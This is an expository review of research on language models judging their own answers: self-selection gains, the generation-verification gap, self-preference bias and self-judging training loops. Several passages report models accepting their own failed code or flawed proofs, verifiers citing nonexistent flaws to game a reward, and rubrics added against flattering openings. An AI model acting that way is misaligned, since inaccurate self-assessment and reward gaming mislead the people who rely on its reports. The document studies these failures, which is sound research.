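Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-[In]Correct*, measured how much a model gains by choosing among its own answers. The model wrote several answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers scored one answer picked at random, then showed the model the whole set, asked it to choose the best answer and scored its choice. The gain is the average score of the chosen answers minus the average score of the random ones.

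They tested 14 models, from LLaMA-2 7B to GPT-4-turbo, on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), trivia (TriviaQA), questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and general instructions (MT-Bench, which GPT-4 scores out of 10). Each cell in the table gives the score of a randomly picked output, then the score of the output the model chose.

| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
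| LLaMA-2 7B | 9.2 → 8.6 | 37.1 → 20.2 | 30.5 → 25.8 | 3.34 → 3.25 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 42.5 → 36.6 | 47.8 → 46.2 | 48.6 → 49.5 | 6.65 → 6.48 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 77.7 → 78.8 | 64.2 → 65.3 | 36.8 → 37.6 | 6.32 → 6.46 |
| LLaMA-3 70B Instruct | 92.2 → 92.8 | 64.2 → 65.3 | 56.2 → 55.1 | 8.60 → 8.79 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.3 → 76.4 | 67.1 → 69.2 | 65.7 → 66.1 | 8.44 → 8.61 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.6 → 94.3 | 79.9 → 80.1 | 77.4 → 79.1 | – |

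The hypothesis under test was that choosing is no better than a random pick. Jiang and colleagues would reject it if a gain as large as the observed one had less than a 5% chance of arising under that hypothesis. By their count, this happened in 2 of 56 experiments, both on trivia, and the other 54 showed no significant gain. (They actually ran 55, because they left out GPT-4-turbo on the benchmark that GPT-4 scores.)

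But failing to reject a hypothesis does not show that it is true. LLaMA-3 70B's gain of 1.1 points on mathematics had a p-value of 0.25, which implies a standard error of about 1.6 points. Only a gain of about 2.7 points or more would have been significant, so the test would usually have missed a real gain of two points.

The experiments are more informative together than individually. The last four models in the table are among the strongest in the study, and their gains were positive in 14 of 15 cases. If choosing made no difference, so that gains and losses were equally likely, 14 or more positive results would occur about once in 2,000 tries. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because the models answered the same questions and the identical trivia figures for the two LLaMA-3 models may be a copying error. Still, small real gains explain these results better than no gain.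 The weaker models often chose worse than chance, so the paper's main claim, that models are "not reliably better" at choosing, holds for the models it tested.

Bad prompts do not fully explain the poor results. Doubling or tripling the number of worked examples for the LLaMA-2 chat models brought no consistent gain. The models did improve when the wrong candidates were easier to spot, choosing far better than at random after the researchers replaced wrong trivia answers with right answers to other questions. A model's real errors are harder to reject because they are answers to which it assigned enough probability to generate them.

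Other studies found much larger gains from self-selection than Jiang and colleagues did. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 1.1 points on GSM8K in their study, but 9.3 points with Universal Self-Consistency, which asks the model for the most consistent answer instead of the best one. The studies also differ in model version and sampling. QwQ-32B gained 12.1 points on competition mathematics by comparing its solutions. InstructRM's 56% win rate over a random pick, however, fits Jiang and colleagues' small gains.

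They also repeated parts of *Self-Refine* and asked the models to compare each revision with the version before it. The models preferred the revision 46.5% to 58.7% of the time, depending on the task. When the task was to include given concepts, revisions often just extended the earlier sentences and ignored the feedback, yet the score kept rising.

### A definition that leads to a test

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the gain from filtering:

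gap = accuracy of the answers the judge keeps − accuracy of all the answers

For a single question, let u be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let w be 1 for an answer that the judge keeps and 0 for one that it drops. With E for an average over the model's answers, the definition becomes:

gap = E[wu] / E[w] − E[u] = Cov(w, u) / E[w]

The covariance, Cov(w, u), is positive when the judge keeps right answers more often than wrong ones. Filtering therefore helps whenever the judge is better than chance *on that question*, even if it judges answers much less well than the model writes them. Suppose six of ten answers are right, and the judge keeps five of those and one wrong one. Then 83% of the kept answers are right, compared with 60% before filtering, so the gap is 23 points.

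A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides each question's gain by the distance to perfect accuracy. In the example, the relative gap is 0.23 / 0.40, or 58%. The ceiling is always 100%, even for questions the model never gets right, unlike in the share of the possible gain used for selectors.

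Training a model on the answers it kept improves it by at most roughly as much as the filtering did. For this to work, the model's answers must vary in quality, its verdicts must be informative about that quality, and the finetuned model must reproduce the filtered answers faithfully. Examining these steps separately exposed a false source of improvement. Some models gained more from training than the filtering could explain, because they had learned to format their answers as the benchmark required.

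The experiments used 128 answers per question from base models, which have no instruction tuning, to exclude the effects of later training. Tests on a few instruction-tuned models were noisier. On mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing with nearly every way of asking for a verdict. When the models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap, but not the absolute gap, rose steadily, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining.

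Different kinds of verdict caught different errors, so combining them helped. Filtering Qwen-2 72B's answers by a single kind of verdict gained 2.1 to 2.5 points, while keeping only answers that passed all three gained 3.7.

For a large enough sudoku grid, a computer can check a solution much faster than it can find one, but a small language model may be unable to do even the check. On four-by-four puzzles, Qwen-2 72B's accuracy was 8.8%, and filtering raised it by 17 points. The versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that most models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but little checked sudoku.

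The gains from repeating the process fell off quickly. When Qwen-1.5 models trained on their own filtered answers to GSM8K, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for the 7-billion-parameter model as for the 72-billion-parameter one. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, so the models were producing fewer of the rare right answers that a later round could have selected.

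### Recognising facts

On trivia questions, which require no reasoning, filtering raised accuracy by less than one point for every Qwen-2 model. Song and colleagues reason that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so checking its own answer doesn't help. Experiments by Davidson and colleagues complicate this.

Researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and finetuned eight open-weight models on paraphrases of them. Every model learned to recognise a fact before it could produce it. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly. The gap between recognising and producing was thus widest for facts that a model had seen only a few times or had begun to forget.

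Leading models showed the same pattern with real facts. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time when someone proposed it, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, the model accepts only the right claim in 70% of cases, only the wrong claim in 2.4%, both in 10%, and neither in the rest. It could both produce and recognise share prices, which appear all over the web, but could do neither with old lottery numbers. More reasoning didn't close the gap between producing and recognising facts.

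The two studies' results probably differ because their candidates came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the candidates themselves, so the right answer was always among them. In self-selection, the model can choose the right answer only if it has produced it at least once, and the wrong answers are ones it already finds plausible. Plausible errors are harder to reject. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 accepted a false chart position for a song more often if the song had held that position in the previous or following week than if the researchers had picked it at random from the top ten.

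Changing facts also cause problems for a judge. In one experiment, models retrained on a new answer to an old question produced only the new answer but accepted both the old and the new. A model asked about each candidate separately may therefore accept an answer that it would no longer give.

### Harder problems and better-written errors

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge their own and one another's answers to about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They measured how often a judge accepted right answers and how often it rejected wrong ones, and found that the two rates depended on different factors.

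Judges accepted correct answers more often on easier problems. This seems to be because a judge usually solves the problem itself and compares results, so when its own solution is wrong, it rejects a correct answer. On the hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. To that extent, judging is no easier than generating, because the judge is solving the problem again. How often judges rejected wrong answers had no clear relationship with difficulty.

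How often the judge caught wrong answers depended on which model wrote them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Every model answered the same problems, so harder questions do not explain the drop. Weak models contradict themselves or make visible slips, while strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

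How often the judge rejects wrong answers has a large effect on selection. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right and the judge accepts 95% of those. If it rejects 68% of the wrong answers, 92% of the accepted answers are right. If it rejects only 17% of the wrong answers, 82% of the accepted answers are right, about two percentage points more than without filtering.

Using a better judge does not necessarily help. On problems of medium difficulty, a model's skill at solving closely predicted its skill at judging. On hard problems, better solvers were barely better judges. GPT-4o and the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B both improved results only slightly, and by similar amounts, when they filtered answers from strong models or answers to very easy or very hard problems.

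In self-selection, the writer and the judge improve together, with opposite effects on the gain from filtering. When Song and colleagues varied the two separately, filtering helped more with a larger judge and less with a larger writer. The relative gap they measured still grew with model size, so the improvement in judging outweighed the improvement in writing for those base models on mathematics, though this may not always hold.

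### Training a model to judge

If solving and judging drew on one skill, training either should improve both. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small Qwen2.5 models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They used GRPO to train one copy of each model to solve mathematics problems and another only to say whether its own solutions were right. They averaged solving accuracy over six benchmarks and tested judging by having every model mark solutions from the same outside model.

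| Model and training | Solving | Tokens per solution | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, trained to solve | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| 1.5B, trained to judge | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| 3B, trained to solve | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| 3B, trained to judge | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7B, trained to solve | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| 7B, trained to judge | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

Models trained only as judges solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and wrote much shorter solutions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the judges being better at noticing errors as they work through a problem. To test this, they gave models partial solutions containing planted mistakes. The 7B model trained as a judge recovered from the mistakes more often than the other versions did.

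They also report that training to solve does not improve judging, but this holds only for the two smaller models. Training to solve left the 1.5B model's judging accuracy near its initial 45.6% and lowered the 3B model's from its initial 59.8%. It raised the 7B model's accuracy from 64.5% by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training to judge. The asymmetry may fade as models grow, but three models from one family are too few to tell. The best results came from alternating the two kinds of training, which raised the 7B model's solving accuracy to 40.3%.

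The model was trained as a judge on solutions labeled right or wrong using reference answers. The result therefore shows that outside evidence about a model's errors is useful, but not that a model can improve by relying on its own judgments.

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) had instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models solve logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Each model judged each of its solutions several times without reference answers, and the researchers kept only the solutions on which enough of its verdicts agreed. They then trained the model to prefer the solutions it had accepted to those it had rejected. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had up to eight.

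One round of this training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 31.0% to 40.7%, compared with 46.6% when the labels came from the answer key. On puzzles with six to eight people, accuracy rose from 10.3% to 17.5%. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy barely changed, from 7.8% to 8.4%. A 12-billion-parameter model that also revised its solutions in response to its own judgments reached 52.8%, almost the same as the 53.6% from training with the answer key.

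Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs about 30% accuracy on these puzzles before its verdicts help more than they harm. But the smallest model started below 8% and the next one at 31%, so the threshold could lie anywhere in between. Song and colleagues' results with small models also fit a threshold of some kind.

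## Whether models favour their own text

A judge may also show self-preference, the tendency to rate its own output above an equally good output from another model. Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge may rate its own output highly for other reasons. The output may deserve the high rating, the judge may be lenient with every output, or it may miss a mistake that it would also have missed in another model's output.

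Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, give an example of deserved preference. Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers to general requests with those of Llama-3.1-70B and preferred its own 52.3% of the time. But a panel of three unrelated models preferred Qwen's answers even more often, 54.5% of the time. The researchers treat a judge's score as the quality of the answer plus a bias, and apply the Bradley-Terry formula:

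P(judge prefers its own answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(δ + b)))

Here δ is how much better the judge's own answer is, and b is the bonus the judge gives itself. Their measure is the difference between this probability and the one for an unbiased judge, whose b is zero. If the two answers are equally good and b is 0.5, the judge prefers its own 62% of the time instead of 50%. If its answer is better by 3, the same bonus raises that probability only from 95% to 97%. The measured bias therefore depends on the opponent as well as the judge.

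### When a bonus changes the outcome

If a model's three candidates deserve grades of 5, 6 and 7 and the model adds one point to each, their order stays the same, so best-of-N returns the same candidate. InstructRM ranked five refinements, all written by FeedME, so an equal bonus for each would not have changed which one went into the training data.

The bonus matters if the system keeps every answer with a grade of at least 7, because the second-best candidate, which deserves 6, now passes too. It also matters if the model's best answer, which deserves 7, competes with another model's answer that deserves 7.5, because the model's answer now gets 8 and wins. An unequal bonus can also change the choice among a model's own candidates. If the judge adds 1.5 points to the candidate that deserves 6 and nothing to the one that deserves 7, it picks the worse one.

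### Recognising one's own summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-chat on summaries of 2,000 news articles. Each model was shown its own summary and one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote either. One prompt asked which summary was better, and another asked which one the model had written. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed 25% of GPT-4's choices and 89% of Llama's, so the researchers averaged the probabilities over both orders.

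The researchers had no human ratings to show which summaries were better, but they found indirect evidence of bias. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average probability of 0.7, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own with a probability of 0.5. If both models applied the same standard, the two probabilities would add up to 1, but here they add up to 1.2. In the experiment, the sum exceeded 1 for every pair of models, so on some articles both models in a pair preferred their own summaries.

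GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. After finetuning on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. The preference of models for their own summaries increased roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them. Panickssery and colleagues present this as initial evidence that recognition causes the preference. However, models finetuned to compare length, vowel counts or readability showed the same relationship, so a cue such as length could cause both recognition and preference.

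The researchers also labelled each summary with its writer's name, sometimes swapping the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, even when the label was false. The labels had no clear effect on the other set or on Llama's preferences.

### The same mistake from another model

A model that got a question wrong may not know which answer is right when it later acts as the judge. It might then choose its own answer half the time out of uncertainty. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

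excess = P(judge prefers its own wrong answer to the right one) − P(judge prefers another model's wrong answer to the right one)

If these probabilities are 0.50 and 0.45, only the difference of five percentage points is self-preference. For tasks with no single right answer, the researchers use answers that other models judged inferior.

They applied this control to four earlier studies, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues and *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), which measured how often judges preferred their own answers when those were objectively worse. Across 16 models and nine datasets, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

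The control also changes which models look biased. Chen and colleagues had found much more bias in small models than in large ones: the gap from the panel's verdicts was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B. Roytburg and colleagues applied the control on the same benchmark, AlpacaEval, and found the opposite.

| Qwen2.5 judge | Average probability of preferring its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
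|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model was close to guessing, and it treated its own bad answers much like bad answers from other sources. The 32B model chose its own bad answers less often, but about half of its preference for them was specific to its own answers.

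On MATH500, the control reduced measured self-preference by an average of 99%, but this average can hide remaining bias. Seven of the 11 judges had a negative excess, which counts as a reduction of more than 100%, while Qwen2.5-72B kept an excess of 20 points. The 20-point estimate is rough because it comes from only 20 wrong answers.

On the news summaries, the control reversed the original finding. GPT-4 preferred its own inferior CNN summaries with a probability of 49%, but other models' inferior summaries with a probability of 67%. GPT-3.5 showed a similar difference. The result depends on GPT-5's judgments of which summaries were inferior, and two summaries that both lose to a third are not necessarily equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues also tried stricter ways of matching the answers and got consistent but noisier results.

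### Bias with objective criteria

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether precise criteria remove the bias. Twelve models judged one another's outputs, one criterion at a time, and the researchers knew the right verdict in every case. Some criteria came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can check, such as using no commas. Others were unit tests from LiveCodeBench, and the judge had to say whether a program would pass.

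Their measure compares two false-positive rates:

ratio = share of its own failures that a judge accepts / average share of unrelated models' failures that it accepts

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Dividing by the rate for models outside the judge's family removes the effect of general leniency. On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 judges had ratios significantly above 1. On IFEval, 11 had ratios above 1, but only two were significantly above it.

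| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Own failures accepted | Unrelated models' failures accepted | Ratio | Accuracy over all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | 65% |

GPT-5 wrongly accepted 128 of its own programs' 337 test failures, but those failures were only about 6% of the total, so its overall accuracy was still 97%. Its ratio is about 20 because it almost never accepted a failure by an unrelated model. Claude Haiku accepted the same share of its own failures, but its ratio is only 1.7 because it also accepted many of other models' failures. The two models are closer when the rates are subtracted rather than divided, but GPT-5's difference of 36 percentage points is still the largest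 in the table, compared with 16 for Haiku.

Zhou and colleagues found that strong models' mistakes tend to be harder to spot, which might explain GPT-5's high ratio. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 for the harder programs and 7 for easier ones, and it accepted none of its own failures in the easiest group that contained any. They also compared GPT-5 with one model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3-235B. Difficulty therefore explains part of GPT-5's high ratio but probably not all of it.

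These controls do not rule out the possibility that a model makes the same mistake as writer and as judge. If GPT-5 misreads a task in both roles, it will accept its own failed answer because it agrees with it, even if it has no preference for its own text. Roytburg and colleagues' check comes closer to ruling this out, because one version used only replacement answers that repeated the judge's wrong answer.

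Style and length may also contribute to self-preference. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same attractive style, the bias of the base Llama-3.1-8B model fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. In Pombal and colleagues' code experiment, the ratio across all judges was 0.9 for the shortest quarter of each judge's own outputs and 5.3 for the longest quarter. If judges favour their own longer programs more, self-preference could affect best-of-N even when every candidate comes from the judge. The ratio was 1.9 for outputs that a judge identified as its own and 0.7 for outputs it did not, which is consistent with the link Panickssery and colleagues reported between self-preference and self-recognition.

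HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, has more subjective criteria, such as whether a reply communicates well. On these conversations, GPT-5 raised its own score by about 4 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B raised its own by about 11, relative to how each judge treated the other models. The two Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves. The verdicts treated as correct were less certain here because they came from a majority vote of five models.

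### Current models

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote each one. The researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer. If a judge ranks its answer second and the others rank it 3.5 on average, the judge's bias is 1.5 places.

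All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places in the ranking. The bias was smaller, 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models judged conversations with simulated patients. Leniency can't explain the bias, because a judge that ranks one answer higher has to rank another lower. Differences in the quality of the answers can't explain it either, because all the judges rank the same answers.

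But the measure doesn't show which judge is right. A model that values thorough answers will probably write thorough ones and rank them highly, which alone would produce a bias. The bias also appeared when the judges weren't told who wrote each answer, and it fell slightly, by 0.09 places, when Ansari and colleagues revealed the names.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures how much more a judge prefers a related model's answers than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six control judges. The difference was positive for most pairs of a judge and a related model.

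### Judges with little or no self-preference

Results on summaries are mixed. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had four models grade summaries in English and Chinese, then compared the score each model gave its own summaries with the average score from the other judges. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its summaries and Llama 3.1 70B underrated its own. However, the measure doesn't separate self-preference from general leniency or harshness, since a judge that gives every model low scores will also appear to underrate itself.

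Zarei and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120b had no overall preference for its own summaries when it compared summaries of similar length. It was the only judge in their study that had also written summaries. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found small effects in both directions for comments on stories. Two judges favoured smaller models from their own family by 3.8 and 2.6 points, and a third disfavoured models from its own family by 2.8 points.

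Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues. Five models, all released before 2025, had described products, research papers and films. The same models then chose between each of these descriptions and one by a person. Żatuchin's measure of the own-model premium is:

premium = average share of wins when a model judges its own text − average share when it judges another model's text

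When judging product descriptions, models preferred their own to the human ones 78.8% of the time, and preferred other models' to the human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of text, the premium for a model's own writing over other models' was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To see whether chance could explain this, Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of matching the five judges to the five writers. Seventeen gave a premium at least as large as the true matching did.

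The experiment would usually have detected a self-preference of 3.4 points or more, but could easily have missed a smaller one. All five models did strongly prefer model-written text. Each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business.

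### How far the results fit together

On code, the two sides of the dispute are closer than they appear from their headline figures. Roytburg and colleagues still found a significant excess in seven of 11 judges on simple Python problems, including 10.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B. Their average of 89.6%, the share of the earlier measurements that came from uncertainty, covers many weak judges and several tasks, so it is compatible with Pombal and colleagues' ratio of 20, which comes from one strong judge on one benchmark.

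The task probably matters because it determines whether a judge can share a mistake with the writer. In the product experiment, every description drew on the same facts and there was no problem to solve, so a shared error was unlikely to affect the choice. A program or a medical answer depends much more on what the model believes. Żatuchin found a premium of 14.8 points in an older experiment where models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or a model-written one. A passage that a model writes from memory restates what the model already believes, so preferring that passage may just mean agreeing with it.

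The age of the models could explain some of the remaining difference. The excess that Roytburg and colleagues measured tended to grow with model size, and their judges were mostly from 2024. Stronger models might therefore show more self-preference. None of these studies applies their control to a model from 2026. Until someone does, the 1.22 places that Ansari and colleagues report could reflect favouritism, shared errors or consistent standards.

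The evidence that models favour their own summaries is weak. The strongest early finding disappeared under Roytburg and colleagues' control, and later studies found effects in both directions or none. There is good evidence that models accept their own failed programs. A developer who lets a model approve its own code faces the same false positives whether the model favours its own text or repeats its own misunderstanding.

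### Panels of judges

Combining judges from different model families is a common remedy for self-preference. If five judges grade an answer and the one that wrote it adds an extra point, the average rises by only 0.2. In a majority vote, the biased judge changes the result only when the other four are evenly split.

Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five judges, the largest from each of five model families, that decided by majority vote. The table compares each judge's ratio on LiveCodeBench with the panel's ratio for the same model's programs.

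| Model whose programs were judged | Ratio when it judges alone | Ratio for the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The reduction was significant for every model except Qwen. On IFEval, the panel lowered GPT-5's ratio from 1.5 to 1.1, but none of the changes there was significant.

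A panel's ratio reflects more than bias. The panel accepted Gemma's failures less than half as often as those of unrelated models, probably because Gemma's mistakes were easier to spot. GPT-5's remaining ratio of 4.2 may also be partly due to subtle mistakes that the other judges missed. The judges also made some of the same errors, which limits how much a vote can correct. On tests that every model's program had failed, their verdicts agreed more often than chance would predict.

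It is less clear what makes a good panel. Pombal and colleagues say accurate judges matter most, followed by a variety of model families. But their analysis of 2,497 possible panels predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio after they vote. That average was also higher for more accurate panels, so the analysis does not show that accurate judges reduce the bias. Removing criteria on which the judges often disagreed lowered self-preference on IFEval, but it also means developers no longer check those criteria.

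Measured bias can also be too low if the panel includes a relative of the model under test. The five-model panel used as the reference on HealthBench included GPT-oss-120B, which comes from the same company as GPT-5. When the researchers removed it, GPT-5's measured ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67. A developer who wants an independent check should therefore leave out both the model that wrote the answer and its relatives.

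## Training a model on its own verdicts

Panels and better prompts can reduce a judge's errors on a fixed set of answers, but in training the answers change. A model that trains on its own verdicts learns to write more of whatever its judge approves, including any wrong answers that the judge lets through. The loop usually has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. The same model judges each answer without seeing a reference answer.
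3. Developers train the model to prefer the answers it approved to the ones it rejected.
4. The process starts again with the newly trained model.

Step 3 often uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to a reward based on how much training has changed the probability of an answer:

reward = β · log [P(answer now) / P(answer before training)]

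Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made an approved answer ten times as likely and a rejected one a tenth as likely. Their rewards are 0.23 and −0.23, which gives a 61% chance that the approved answer is preferred. Further training pushes this figure towards 100%, whether or not the approved answer is right.

### From Constitutional AI to self-rewarding models

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic described an early version of the loop in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts that invited harmful replies. It then criticised each answer according to a written principle and revised it, often several times with different principles. In one example, a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The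 model then criticised this as an invasion of privacy and revised its answer to decline the request. The researchers finetuned the model on the revisions, much as in ILF, except that the model wrote the comments.

In the second stage, the finetuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a model chose the one that better followed a principle. These choices served as the harmlessness labels for training a reward model, which was used for reinforcement learning. People wrote the principles, about ten in total, and labelled which answers were more helpful.

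Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But these crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive ones. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the new judging standard rather than better labels.

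*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to summarisation. On summarisation and two kinds of dialogue, training on a model's preference labels worked about as well as training on human ones. Training also improved on a finetuned baseline when the labeller was the exact model that training started from. This result is the closest to self-judging, but beating the baseline is easier than matching human labels. It is compatible with InstructRM's weak results, because a judge only slightly better than chance on single summaries can still improve a model when training uses many comparisons.

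In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues used the model being trained as its own judge in every round. They reported that it improved at both following instructions and judging. A judge that changes during training can also get worse, or become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) examines this risk with moral arguments, which have no answer key. Its judge compares each pair of arguments in both orders and counts the pair as a tie if the verdict changes with the order. On arguments that people had rated, a 4-billion-parameter judge left 33.5% of pairs undecided and a 31-billion-parameter judge left 10.7%. When they did decide, the smaller judge agreed with people 78.5% of the time and the larger judge about as often. Both did little better than chance on pairs that people had rated almost equal. The larger judge's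 advantage was mainly that it was more consistent. The paper describes models trained on their own verdicts as "decisive but pliable".

### Self-judging in laboratories' training

Developers now use self-judging in large models, but they combine it with outside evidence. Readers can miss this when the process is called "self-improvement", which Yang and colleagues define as a loop that runs without continuing human supervision but can include outside verifiers, reward models and teacher models.

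Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares pairs of its own answers on tasks that have no exact check, such as creative writing. Its judgments also draw on outside evidence. Moonshot first uses preference data to train the model to judge, and people write some of the rubrics it applies. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating the judge with results from tasks that software can check, and expects the improvement to carry over to subjective tasks. It may carry over only partly, since Kadavath and colleagues' models were much worse at predicting their own accuracy on tasks unlike those in their training.

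Some of Kimi K2's rubrics exist to prevent cheating. For example, an answer may not open by praising the user's question or explain why the answer itself is good. These rubrics also discourage phrases such as "this may not be accurate", and Moonshot warns that the model may sound too certain as a result.

Pairwise comparison makes one kind of failure harder to see. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains a model to reason about sound, turns its verdicts on K of its own answers into rewards:

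reward of an answer = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (K − 1)

With five answers, an answer that wins two comparisons, ties one and loses one gets 2.5 / 4, or 0.625. If each pair gets one verdict, the average reward is always 0.5, however good or bad the answers are, so it can't be used to detect a judge that has become too lenient. *AudioRSI* keeps a separate, equally weighted reward for a correct final answer.

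Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, give the most detailed account of how to build a judge for such a loop. Mathematical proofs have no final number to match, and the Chinese company DeepSeek found that its model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The researchers had mathematicians grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a verifier to predict the grades:

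score reward = 1 − |predicted grade − expert grade|

This reward has a loophole, because a verifier can give a flawed proof the right grade while citing a flaw that isn't there. Mathematicians therefore also graded the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the problems in an analysis were real. Adding its score to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, without changing how accurately the verifier graded proofs.

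The proof-writing model then had to grade its own work as well. Its reward gives a weight of 0.76 to the verifier's grade for the proof and 0.24 to the quality of the self-assessment. If the format is right and the written analysis is sound, the rewards are:

| Verifier's grade for the proof | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

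When a proof is wrong, the model receives some reward for reporting the failure and none for claiming success. A correct proof receives far more, so the reward encourages the model to find and fix errors before it finishes.

In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced the mathematicians' grades. The system analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any reported problems. A proof got the top grade only if the meta-verifier confirmed none of them. These labels agreed well with expert judgment. The loop ran without new human grades only after experts had trained both judges.

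Experts also graded the final proofs. With heavy use of repeated attempts and verification, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score that year was 90. These results show that a system built on model judgments can produce correct proofs, but they don't separate the effect of self-assessment from the effects of the verifier or the extra computation.

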